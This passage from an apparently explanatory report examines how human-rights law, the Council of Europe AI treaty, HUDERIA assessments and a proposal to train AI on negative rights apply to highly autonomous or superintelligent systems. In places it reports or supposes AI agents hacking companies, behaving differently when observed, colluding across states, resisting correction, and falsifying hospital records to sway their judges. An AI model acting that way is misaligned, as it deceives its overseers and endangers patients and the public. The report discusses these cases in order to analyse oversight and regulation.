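States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, whether an intelligence agency or a private contractor carries them out. Such activities must still respect international law, including human rights. The treaty still covers any civilian uses of the same systems. It does not cover national defence at all.

The treaty's research exclusion is narrower than the AI Act's. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Testing with that potential is not excluded, even if no one planned a real-world trial. OpenAI's test in July 2026 would probably have met this condition, since the company gave agents a hacking task without the usual filters, and any computer the agents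 broke into could have held people's private data. The treaty doesn't specify who must be able to use a system before it counts as available, so a company whose staff already work with an unreleased model would find it hard to call that model unavailable.

On these two points, the treaty suits advanced AI better than the AI Act does. But it would require the American government, not OpenAI, to act, and the United States has not ratified it.

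### How the limits arose

The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that this setting affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors.

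Press reports during the talks described the United States as the main opponent of binding rules for companies, with support from several other countries outside the EU. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies too. The Council of Europe (2023) published a provisional draft that December, before the third and final reading. The negotiators compromised on the choice in Article 3.

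Civil-society groups published an open letter in early 2024 calling for the same rules for companies as for governments, and no blanket exemption for national security. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which had representatives in the EU's delegation, criticised the draft as largely declarative. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly also regretted the unequal treatment of public and private actors.

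The drafters copied the wording of the treaty's defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding Statute of 1949, which places national defence outside the organisation's scope.

The best argument for the compromise was that a treaty that included the United States would be more valuable than a stricter one without it. The United States signed on the first day, but more than two years later it has not ratified, so the compromise has not yet made it a party to the treaty.

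### No court of its own

The Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives, will oversee the treaty. It can discuss problems, hold public hearings and recommend how to interpret the text, but its recommendations are not binding. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it when necessary rather than on a fixed schedule, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks.

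Each state must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A party can leave with little more than three months' notice.

Individuals cannot sue a state under the AI Framework Convention at the European Court of Human Rights. They can still bring claims there under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the judges sometimes consult other Council of Europe treaties when they interpret it. For everyday enforcement, Article 26 of the Framework Convention requires each state to have an independent oversight body with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. A well-funded national regulator would probably achieve more than the Conference of the Parties, but the treaty provides no way to force a government to fund one.

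### Signatures and ratifications

In late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories and was not yet in force. Albania was the most recent to sign, on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the EU had ratified it, depositing its ratification in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

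The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. It joined on behalf of its 27 countries, none of which is listed separately, so the three will almost certainly have to come from the Council's other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

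The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after three full months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four more states ratified before the end of December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027. The first national reports would be due two years later.

The Biden administration signed the treaty, but American ratification looks unlikely for now. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only after the treaty enters into force and with the consent of every party.

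### HUDERIA, tried on a very autonomous system

The treaty obliges states to have risks assessed but prescribes no method. The Council of Europe has developed one separately, called HUDERIA, from an original proposal by the Alan Turing Institute in London. It is optional for companies and governments alike. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides an assessment into four parts:

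1. **Context-based risk analysis:** the team examines the system's purpose, design and planned use, and decides whether a full assessment is necessary.
2. **Stakeholder engagement:** the team consults people whom the system may affect.
3. **Risk and impact assessment:** the team estimates each harm's seriousness, reach, reversibility and probability.
4. **Mitigation plan:** the team tries first to avoid each harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people's previous situation, and only then to compensate them.

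The team then repeats the assessment as the system and its surroundings change. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page, the general method was approved in February 2025 and the detailed questions on context in February 2026. The April 2026 edition still lacked the detailed materials on stakeholder engagement and on who is responsible for what.

In a hypothetical case, Norway's health authorities want an AI agent to run the country's hospitals. It would schedule operations, decide which patients wait, order supplies and rewrite its own planning software, and it would plan better than any of its human supervisors. The table lists some of HUDERIA's questions in shortened form.

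| Question | Can the team answer it before release? |
|---|---|
| Does the system have a significant role in a high-impact sector? | Yes, it runs hospitals |
| How many people could it affect? | Yes, about 5.6 million |
| Have similar designs already proved themselves for this purpose? | Yes, and the answer is no |
| Is it inherently hard to explain, predict or verify? | Yes, it is, but the team cannot list everything it might therefore do |
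| Does it have an override and limits on its own scope? | Partly; testers can see that they exist, but not that they will hold against a more capable system |
| Do its operators fully understand its limitations? | Partly; the team can check their training, but nobody fully knows the limitations |
| Could people repurpose it, or could its capabilities escalate? | Only for changes that someone has thought of |
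| How likely is a loss of control, and could people reverse it? | No |

The answers available before release are already alarming. For a design without a track record, HUDERIA recommends extra safeguards such as independent expert review or a carefully supervised pilot. A pilot in Tromsø would reveal many scheduling errors, but it would reveal much less about an agent that recognised the pilot and behaved differently once it ran every hospital.

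The missing probability matters most. Suppose the agent would save 200 lives a year, but a loss of control would kill 10,000 patients. If the chance of losing control is 5% a year, the expected loss is 500 lives a year, far more than the agent saves. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected loss is one life a year, and the agent looks well worth using. Nobody currently knows which figure is closer to the truth. HUDERIA lets the authorities or the project team decide how to combine probability with the other factors. They could refuse any risk of irreversible disaster, however improbable, but nothing obliges them to.

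For such a system, the most useful part of the method may be its "zero questions" about whether to build or deploy it at all. These include whether existing technology could do the job better and whether there are enough people and resources to manage the risks. The AI Act's fundamental-rights impact assessment has no equivalent questions. A Norwegian team that answered them honestly might give the agent a much smaller job, such as proposing operating schedules for a planner to approve.

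Repeating the assessment helps when a system changes gradually and people can still correct it, but it cannot make up for a wrong first decision about a system that can resist correction. It may then be impossible to restore people's previous situation or compensate them, so the harm would have to be avoided or reduced beforehand.

### Could the treaty hold a rule on superintelligence?

Article 16(4) could support a limited rule against putting AI systems in charge of hospitals or power stations if people cannot reliably shut them down. A state could decide that this use is incompatible with human rights and ban it. The Conference of the Parties could recommend the same interpretation to all parties, who would have to consider it in good faith. This would not require a new treaty, but governments would have to be willing to legislate.

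Article 16(4) is a poor basis for a ban on *developing* superintelligence, because it concerns "certain uses" of AI, and training a model is not obviously a use. The treaty's research exclusion is another obstacle. A state could still ban such development, since it may protect people more than the treaty requires, but the treaty would not oblige other states to do the same.

The parties could amend the treaty, but an amendment takes effect only once every one of them has accepted it. If there were 20 parties and each had an independent 95% chance of accepting, the chance that all of them would is:

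0.95^20 ≈ 36%

A protocol, an additional treaty that binds only the states that ratify it, is more promising. The AI treaty's preamble expressly allows for further instruments on specific issues. The Council of Europe has also used a protocol to impose a ban before. In January 1998, less than a year after scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep, it opened for signature a protocol to its biomedicine convention that prohibits cloning human beings. The protocol entered into force in 2001, although Germany and the United Kingdom have never signed it.

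Cloning was easier to regulate because lawyers could define it in a sentence and no government thought its economy or security depended on it. A protocol on superintelligence would need a definition that regulators can apply before the system exists, probably based on dangerous capabilities and whether people can still control it. The protocol would have to cover private developers without the choice in Article 3, and apply during training and in-house use. It would also need inspectors, because a conference of diplomats cannot check what happens in a data centre.

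Even a protocol with all of this, ratified by every member state, would probably not cover a superintelligence project run by a defence ministry. Its drafters could drop the exclusions for research and national security, but the defence exclusion would be harder to remove because it comes from the Council of Europe's own Statute.

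## Four scenarios for who controls superintelligence

A treaty between governments protects people less well if a company controls the most powerful AI. The Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) and the Norwegian Human Rights Institution (NIM) examined this problem in a joint report published in December 2025. They imagine four versions of 2030, in which companies, states, a global body or nobody controls superintelligence.

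All four scenarios assume that AI keeps improving until an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, produces superintelligence by 2030. They also assume that the United States and China lead the race, and that laws and institutions develop from those that already exist or are on the political agenda. For each kind of controller, Teknologirådet and NIM wrote a short story that includes Norway's role, then analysed which rights the scenario would strengthen or weaken. They mention no interviews or workshops and give no probabilities, so their conclusions rest on legal reasoning about invented situations.

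That reasoning starts from the roles that human-rights law gives to states and people. The law binds states because they have powers such as imprisoning people or refusing them benefits. Superintelligence would be a third actor, able to make its own decisions but neither a state nor a citizen. Its effect on rights would therefore depend on who can direct it and whether the law binds them.

Suppose a superintelligent system ranks a patient in Bergen too low for a heart operation, and nobody can tell her why. States owe human-rights duties to everyone within their jurisdiction, not only to citizens. Under existing law, her position would be roughly this:

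| Who controls the system | Who owes her human-rights duties | Where she could complain |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign companies | Norway; the companies have only a non-binding responsibility | Norwegian courts and then Strasbourg, against Norway; Norwegian courts for ordinary claims against the company |
| The Norwegian state | Norway | Norwegian courts, then Strasbourg |
| A global body | The states that carry out its decisions | The courts of those states; probably nowhere against the body itself |
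| Nobody | Norway, as far as it can still act | Norwegian courts and Strasbourg, if their judgments still have any effect |

Norway allows her to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee instead of going to Strasbourg. NIM, an independent body linked to parliament, does not handle individual complaints.

### Companies in control

In the first scenario, a few American and Chinese companies own the models, the data and the computing infrastructure. Norway buys access for its public services. At first people are enthusiastic, because hospital queues shrink and energy use falls. But the systems run in foreign data centres, and when officials ask about a mistake, the companies reply that they supply the service "as is" and that the state is responsible for its use. The benefits go mainly to people who can pay or can provide personal data in exchange.

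The companies are right that the state remains responsible. In *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993), a case about corporal punishment at a private school, the Strasbourg court held that a state cannot escape its obligations by delegating them to private bodies. The patient could therefore sue Norway, which would struggle to defend a decision it cannot explain. But a ruling for the patient would not give Norway access to the model, so the same thing could happen to other patients.

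Teknologirådet and NIM go further and argue that Norwegian courts would have no jurisdiction over the superintelligence. This overstates the law, because the GDPR applies in Norway through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, and a court can order a company that sells services there to pay damages. The argument is stronger as a point about dependence, since a government may not dare to enforce a judgment against a company if its hospitals cannot run without that company's system. In the scenario, the Digital Omnibus also removes critical high-risk rules from the AI Act under trade pressure from the United States and China, but the actual amendment postponed the high-risk duties.

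### What human-rights due diligence adds

Under the non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, even if the local government does not enforce them. They should carry out due diligence, which means assessing the harm they might cause, acting on what they find, checking whether that works and reporting publicly. Due diligence also covers harm linked to their products through business relationships, so an AI developer should consider how hospitals use its system. A company that has caused or contributed to harm should help to put it right, for instance through compensation.

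The Principles create no body to hear complaints. The closest substitute comes from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, whose guidelines for multinational companies include the same standard. Participating countries, which do not include China, must have a contact point that handles complaints. The patient could bring a complaint against an American company, but the contact point can only offer mediation and publish its findings.

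Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, finds that some major AI companies have only very general human-rights policies that don't explain how particular rights apply to their products, and that these companies tend not to offer independent complaints mechanisms. More detailed policies might not solve this. Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, warns that people can mistake good scores on official indicators for compliance, which leaves companies regulating themselves.

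The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* makes due diligence compulsory for very large companies. They must identify actual and potential harm to human rights and the environment, prevent or reduce it, provide remedies and run a complaints procedure. The EU cut the directive back in February 2026, before any company had to comply with it. The table draws on summaries from the law firm Eubelius, JD Supra (*EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*) and the European Parliament (*Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*).

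| | Before the cutbacks | Now |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million in EU turnover | Over €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Claims for damages | Partly EU-wide rules | Mainly national law |
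| Companies must comply from | 2027 at the earliest | July 2029 |

Google and Microsoft are far above the new threshold, but a smaller developer could build a very dangerous model without reaching it. The directive is also narrower than the Guiding Principles. After a sale, it covers only business partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, and has no provision on what customers do with it. The patient could argue that any harm comes from the developer's own operations, because the developer runs the model in its own data centres. The developer would answer that the hospital made the decision.

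The rule on a company's own operations could matter even more for a model used only inside the company, because the directive, unlike most of the AI Act, does not depend on a sale or release. A large developer could therefore have to assess whether an unreleased model endangers people's lives, since "potential" harm counts and companies must deal with the most severe and likely harm first. Nobody has tested this reading. A company may also base its initial search for risks solely on reasonably available information, and little is available about a loss of control.

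### States in control

In the second scenario, the great powers have taken direct control of their most advanced systems. Norway uses part of its oil fund to set up a national AI company, which gets models and hardware from leading technology companies in exchange for access to Norwegian data centres. By 2030 "the Norwegian superintelligence" helps with the budget, energy policy, emergency planning and health care. A new regulator and an ethics council supervise it, but people find it increasingly hard to overrule its recommendations. The police act on predictions before crimes happen, and rivalry with other states' systems becomes a justification for ever wider surveillance.

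The patient is in a stronger legal position here, because the state that owes her the duties also owns the system. A court can order the state to disclose records or stop using the system. But even with full access, nobody may be able to explain the decision. Teknologirådet and NIM cite *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), in which the EU's Court of Justice warned that opaque AI could deprive people of an effective remedy. The case concerned air passenger screening, and the Court ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. A similar rule for hospitals would prevent Norway from using much of what makes superintelligence attractive.

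Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private contractor runs the system. Recital 24 explains that national security remains each member state's own responsibility, and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

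The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an EU country's intelligence service shared its system with hospitals or the ordinary police, the Act would cover that use. But the country could keep its most capable system inside the defence ministry, and none of the Act's rules on AI systems would apply to it. The AI Framework Convention has its own exclusion for defence, so it would not cover the system either.

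The European Convention on Human Rights still applies to armed forces and intelligence services. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Strasbourg court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required independent authorisation at the start, continuing supervision and an independent review afterwards. People do not always have to prove that a secret service targeted them to challenge surveillance. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the court let a journalist challenge the surveillance law itself because it might affect any mobile phone user and Russia offered no effective remedy.

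Article 15 of the Convention allows states to suspend some rights, including privacy and free expression, during a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. They can never suspend the bans on torture and slavery. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also protects freedom of thought in emergencies, which could matter if a system can infer people's opinions from what they read.

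Judges review such emergency measures. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the Strasbourg court accepted that Britain faced an emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but held that detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely was disproportionate. This review would be harder in the Norwegian scenario, because superintelligence increasingly decides who counts as a threat. Judges would have to assess a danger that the government may understand only through the system's analysis.

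State control also gives little protection to people in other countries. A Swede could probably sue Norway if the Norwegian system analysed their data in Oslo, because in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights allowed two men living abroad to complain about British interception. A Norwegian profiled by an American or Chinese system could not take either country to an equivalent court.

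### A global body in control

In the third scenario, American and Chinese intelligence services discover that their countries' superintelligent systems have been communicating with each other. Soon afterwards, both systems make identical scientific breakthroughs using confidential data from both countries. Alarmed, the great powers agree to slow development and partly roll back their most advanced models. The UN and a Chinese-initiated AI organisation set up a World AI Control Panel. Under a "red line" protocol, no system may contact another state's system, change its own code or take control of military capabilities without human involvement.

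Teknologirådet and NIM consider this the best scenario for human rights. Europe can keep its courts and standards, while global rules protect against the worst dangers. In the more hopeful version, people can complain and receive compensation at local, regional and global levels. Teknologirådet and NIM do not explain how the global part would work, and existing international organisations are a poor model. The UN is not a party to the main human-rights treaties, and it has immunity in national courts. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because of the UN's immunity.

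Suppose the panel ordered Norway to switch off the system that plans heart operations, and the patient's operation was cancelled. She could try suing Norway for carrying out the order. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice annulled EU measures that implemented UN sanctions against a Saudi businessman, because he had no chance to defend himself. The Strasbourg court ruled similarly on Swiss sanctions in *Al-Dulimi* (2016). But these cases would help her only if a state carried out the decision. In the scenario, a global superintelligence with judicial powers oversees the others. If it disabled the hospital's system directly, there might be no Norwegian decision for her to challenge.

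After *Kadi*, the Security Council appointed an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its al-Qaeda sanctions list. A global AI body could have a similar office from the start, with access to technical evidence and the power to suspend decisions. The office would also need to be independent of the great powers, which in this scenario dominate the negotiations and push through their own priorities.

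### Nobody in control

In the fourth scenario, open and leaked models have spread so widely that companies, criminals, activists and private individuals all run their own superintelligent agents. One open system develops an antibiotic that saves millions of lives, and people use the same model to create resistant bacteria. Some researchers suspect the systems keep the world chaotic to preserve their own freedom of action. Rich people buy private protection, and groups with the strongest systems demand sovereignty for their own small states. Teknologirådet and NIM compare the result to the philosophers' "state of nature", in which power replaces law.

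The Norwegian state remains a legal duty-bearer for as long as it exists. In *Ilaşcu and Others v. Moldova and Russia* (2004), the Strasbourg court held that Moldova still had duties towards people in Transnistria, a breakaway region it did not control. It had to take the diplomatic, economic, judicial and other measures that were still in its power. By analogy, if unknown attackers used an agent to disable the Bergen hospital, Norway might be responsible for never having given the hospital a backup that works without a network connection, but it would not be responsible for failing to take measures beyond its power.

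States' duty to regulate dangers from private actors matters most before such a situation arises, because governments can still restrict a model's release before thousands of people have copied it. Teknologirådet and NIM describe the scenario as a variant of the tragedy of the commons, in which governments avoid limiting the technology because it serves their short-term interests, until none of them can protect any of their interests.

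### Whether rights need a controller bound by law

According to the Norwegian Board of Technology, human rights are weaker without "a responsible actor bound by legal obligations". This claim is convincing for the fourth scenario, because a right to privacy means little if nobody can stop an intrusion or compensate the victim.

Teknologirådet and NIM conclude from the first scenario that state control over superintelligence is essential, because companies lack human-rights obligations. That claim is less convincing as an argument for state ownership, since a parliament can give companies binding duties without taking them over, as the EU did with the GDPR. Private companies also run nuclear power stations under state licences. Regulation fails in the scenario largely because its premise is that companies are too powerful to regulate. That might well happen, but it is a reason to regulate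 them before they become so powerful.

The controller of a system may also be unable to fulfil its legal duties. In the third scenario, both great powers owned their systems but did not know what the systems were doing. If nobody can direct or shut down a superintelligent system, it matters much less whether its owner is a company or a ministry.

### The danger of concentrated control

A single controller of superintelligence may become strong enough to ignore the laws that bind it. Teknologirådet and NIM recognise this and conclude that superintelligence could make the state too powerful. In their second scenario, the controller is a government that has every relevant human-rights duty, but parliament and the courts struggle to restrain it.

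The same worry applies to companies. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI (TU, *FNs menneskerettssjef advarer*). He also shared the fear that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence (Euronews, *UN rights chief warns AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, 2026). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists autocracies that rely on AI among the main challenges of a period when AI could bring a century of technological progress within a few years.

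AI makes concentration more dangerous because governments have always needed people to carry out their orders. Suppose an unlawful surveillance programme needs 200 officials, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing or alerting a journalist. The chance that all of them stay silent is:

0.98^200 ≈ 1.8%

If AI does most of the work and only ten officials are needed:

0.98^10 ≈ 82%

The figures are only illustrative, because real officials influence one another. But each time AI replaces an official, there is one fewer person who might refuse, and human-rights law provides no substitute for that person.

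Giving everyone their own superintelligence would lead back to the fourth scenario. A better response is to divide authority over a small number of systems. A government might run one, while an independent regulator could shut it down and a court would have to approve its use against individuals. Teknologirådet and NIM suggest something similar in the third scenario, where a joint Nordic body controls the region's superintelligence so that no single government does. Such a division would still fail if the people holding these powers depended on the system's advice about when to use them.

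### How much weight the scenarios can bear

The scenarios help identify gaps, such as the lack of a global complaints body. They cannot show which kind of control is most likely, and some of their conclusions follow from their premises. Global control looks good partly because the scenario assumes that the great powers agree to roll back their models, which is the hardest part to achieve.

All four scenarios also assume superintelligence by 2030. Teknologirådet and NIM cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would surpass people at most kinds of task by 2047. That survey dates from 2023, before much of AI's recent progress, so it is also a weak guide to what will happen by 2030. The five scenarios that CFG, a think tank in Brussels, published in July 2025 vary in both the speed of progress and how concentrated development is. In one, progress plateaus because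 of a shortage of data. Without such a scenario, Teknologirådet and NIM cannot show which of their recommendations would still make sense if superintelligence did not arrive.

In the AlgorithmWatch position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to building policy around ideas like superintelligence. They take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to focus on who is accountable for AI. The Norwegian analysis partly meets this objection, because its main questions are who is in control and who can be held responsible. A patient could ask the same questions today about a much less capable AI system in a hospital.

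Scenarios with a single controller also leave out mixed cases, which may be the most likely. Even "the Norwegian superintelligence" depends on models and hardware from technology companies. If one of these companies withdrew its model or secretly changed it, the Norwegian state would still have the same duties to the patient in Bergen, but it would no longer control the system that decides about her operation.

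## A proposal to build human rights into AI systems

The rules in the earlier cases bind the companies and governments behind an AI system. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose that advanced systems themselves avoid violating human rights, and that international regulation rest on the same list of rights. They include only *negative* rights, which protect people from interference (for example, the rights to life, property and freedom from torture), and leave out *positive* rights, which entitle people to things such as schooling or a pension.

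### Why a list of rules is not enough

Suppose a public hospital in Porto tells an AI agent to cut its costs by up to €10 million a year. The managers forbid it to cancel emergency operations or reduce the number of nurses. Frail patients cost the most, so the agent sends them home a day early and makes booking so difficult that other chronically ill people go elsewhere. Neither plan breaks the managers' rules. If the managers ban both, the agent will move on to the next cheapest plan, which they may not have thought of either. AI researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, and it gets worse as agents become better at finding plans.

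A right to life or physical security covers some of these plans without anyone having to foresee them. A right to property would also have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. In *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Bajgar and Horenovsky would still keep specific rules where they work, and human rights would apply to cases those rules don't cover.

### Why only negative rights

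Every AI system should avoid killing people, but there is no reason for every system to provide health care, which is mainly the state's job. Negative rights, such as the right not to be killed, are also less controversial internationally, which matters because the proposal calls for binding rules that many countries enforce. It treats agreement on a full set of "human values" as unrealistic. Governments can agree to protect life without agreeing on the religious, ethical or political reasons for doing so, and practically every country already protects life, physical integrity and property to some extent.

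According to the proposal, even authoritarian governments would not want AI violating rights on its own initiative in their streets. That is plausible, but the same governments may want AI to track dissidents on their orders, and the proposal does not address military and security uses. Countries that agree on a right to property may also disagree about whether training a model on someone's novel violates it.

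### From a right to a penalty

The authors turn an abstract right into something a system can learn in four steps:

1. An international convention lists the protected rights.
2. Courts, possibly with a specialised international agency, decide whether particular conduct violates them. Conduct complies with human rights if this system of courts would judge that it does.
3. Developers train an AI system to predict that judgment for each plan before carrying it out.
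4. The system rejects plans that are too likely to violate a right, and prefers safer plans among the rest.

The training material would include human-rights judgments, criminal cases, statutes, legal commentary and people's feedback on real or imagined plans. Private firms would supply much of it, under strict regulation. Developers could test a system on cases left out of its training material.

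The paper reports a test of a simple version on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Given a description of a recommendation algorithm that shows people conspiracy videos because believers' clicks are easier to predict, GPT-3 answered that this violated freedom of thought. Models have improved enormously since then, so making a system act on its judgment is probably harder now than getting it to judge a written plan. The models behind the Hugging Face break-in, for example, could almost certainly have explained that hacking a company is illegal.

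For this second problem, the authors suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward that a system earns for its task. The penalty has to be large enough that success at the task can never outweigh a serious risk to someone's rights:

penalty = highest possible reward ÷ highest acceptable probability of a violation

The acceptable probability must be extremely low but above zero, since almost every action carries some risk. If the Porto hospital accepts a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, the penalty is €10 million ÷ 0.001 = €10 billion. The figures in this example are invented.

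| Plan | Saving | Chance of a violation | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy cheaper generic medicines | €2 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | €10,000 | Attractive |
| Sign a cheaper cleaning contract | €3 million | 1 in 5,000 | €2 million | Allowed, but less attractive |
| Send frail patients home early | €6 million | 1 in 50 | €200 million | Rejected |

The paper's formula is slightly different and seems to contain a slip. It divides the highest reward by the probability with which the system should *respect* the right, so at 99.9% the penalty would be only about €10.01 million. The expected penalty for sending patients home early would then be about €200,000, and the agent would choose that plan.

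The method also needs a limit on the reward, because an unlimited reward could outweigh any penalty. A hospital's savings have a natural limit, but the paper acknowledges that some goals do not. The paper also proposes making the penalty part of the system's goal. An agent whose only goal was savings would have a reason to look for ways past a separate filter that blocked its worst plans.

### Conflicts, inaction and small risks

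Rights can conflict even in a simple case. If a hospital patient has tuberculosis, telling the people who shared her ward protects their health but reveals her diagnosis. According to the proposal, courts weigh most rights against each other case by case, and an AI system could learn to imitate this. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, can never be outweighed.

The system's own task must never justify a violation, so the agent could not reveal the diagnosis to save money. But the €6 million the hospital saves through early discharges might fund operations that save more lives than are lost because of the discharges. The proposal would leave such a choice to exceptions defined in advance or to a legitimate public authority. The agent would therefore have to ask people, which seems right for a decision about whose life to put at risk.

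Harm through inaction is more difficult to address, because an agent that lets a waiting list grow does not obviously interfere with anyone. The authors accept that a right to health care has a negative side, that nobody should obstruct access to it, but they would include this only where countries agree. When a system is unsure whether a plan is permissible, it should choose a clearly permissible alternative, ask a person, or do nothing if that is safe. But if the Porto agent orders the hospital's oxygen, doing nothing could kill patients. The authors' closest answer to such emergencies is "pessimism", which means choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

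A small risk to many people raises another problem. Suppose a cheaper disinfectant gives each of 200,000 patients an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal infection. Each patient's risk is far below the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000, but the chance that at least one person dies is:

1 − 0.99999^200,000 ≈ 86%

The proposed method handles this if the agent assesses the whole plan, and it would set a higher penalty when several people might die. It fails if the agent decides about each patient separately.

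Case law is a poor guide here, because families can rarely prove that the disinfectant caused a particular death. In the Swiss climate case, the four women lost because they did not meet the test for bringing individual claims. An AI system that learned only who won and lost could wrongly conclude that the court had found Switzerland's policy acceptable. The authors concede that their approach gives limited protection against risks that arise from complex effects across society.

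### Rights that courts have built up case by case

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives little guidance on what a hospital may cut. *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017) concerned a man who died after a series of hospital treatments. The European Court of Human Rights held that medical negligence alone does not normally make the state responsible for a death under Article 2 if the state has proper rules in place. It made a narrow exception for patients denied life-saving emergency treatment.

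A system trained on this judgment might treat discharging frail patients early as permitted. But the judges were deciding when a *state* violates the Convention, and a Portuguese court could still hold the hospital liable for negligence. The proposal adds criminal law and the other sources because few past cases involve AI and case law alone is not enough. Under the proposal, later judgments would also override outdated ones, so developers would have to keep retraining their systems as the law changes.

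### A system that learns to satisfy the judges

An agent that avoids penalties by predicting a court's decisions could also avoid them by influencing the court. For example, the Porto agent might word patients' records so that deaths after early discharge seem to have other causes. Bajgar and Horenovsky call this problem one of the main open challenges.

They suggest giving the human judges AI assistance and letting them revise decisions when long-term effects or past deception come to light. A system would then have to expect later scrutiny from more capable assessors. They also describe an experiment in which a random draw determines whether the system carries out a plan. If the plan is not carried out, a later, better-equipped court judges it without having felt its effects.

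These ideas could work for systems somewhat more capable than their judges. A superintelligent system, however, might also influence the AI that assists the court, and a future penalty would not deter a system that can stop people from imposing it.

### Training duties and the case for stopping

Tzimas (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, also wants AI to learn human rights, and would legally require programmers, manufacturers and owners to teach them. They would train systems on treaties, judgments, legal theory and many examples of how to apply rights in different circumstances. A policing system told to reduce crime, for instance, would have to learn to do so without violating rights. Tzimas admits that nobody can be certain this training will work, because autonomous systems may interpret rights unpredictably.

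He therefore also treats human rights as grounds for prohibiting AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. He argues that if such systems would probably be hostile, states must end research at least "one step" before anyone creates them. Bajgar and Horenovsky focus on constraining advanced systems and do not propose such a ban.

Tzimas would object even to friendly superintelligence. He argues that legal systems assume humans are the most intelligent beings, and that human rights cannot legitimise something that destroys this foundation. This argument is weaker than the one about danger, because human rights protect people's lives, freedom and political participation, but no treaty gives people a right to remain the most intelligent beings. If people reliably controlled a superintelligent system and used it to cure diseases, it is hard to see whose rights its intelligence alone would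 violate.

### A bill of rights for people

Yuval Shany's proposed international AI bill of human rights would protect people who encounter AI, without prescribing how developers should train it. Shany lists seven rights, which might help a patient in Porto as follows:

| Proposed right | What it might mean for the patient |
|---|---|
| Access to AI | She can benefit from a safe diagnostic system that is reasonably available |
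| Privacy | The hospital cannot freely use AI to infer sensitive facts about her |
| Freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness | The hospital checks whether the agent sends poorer patients home earlier |
| Transparency and explainability | She learns that an agent recommended her discharge, and why |
| Freedom from manipulation | The agent cannot exploit her fears to persuade her to leave |
| A human decision and human contact | A doctor makes or properly reviews the decision |
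| Accountability | Someone is responsible for any harm, and she can obtain a remedy |

The right of access is largely a positive right, the kind that Bajgar and Horenovsky leave to states. Shany's rights also have limits. He accepts that good explanations may be technically impossible for some systems, and that society would then have to choose between using a system it cannot explain and doing without it. He is stricter about human decisions, and would not let a patient's consent justify leaving a life-and-death decision entirely to AI.

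Experts whom Shany consulted thought that states were unlikely to agree on a global treaty, and that the content of any such treaty would be weak. He therefore recommends starting with a non-binding text, as states did with the Universal Declaration before they turned it into treaties. Such a text could influence courts and companies sooner than a treaty. But none of the seven rights specifically concerns a loss of control. Also, a doctor who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning may add little by approving its decision.

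Shany is also open to building human rights into AI systems. Shany's *In Claude We Trust?* discusses a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. Shany argues that protections built into the model would be more reliable than terms a company negotiates with a government.

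### What developers have written into their models' rules

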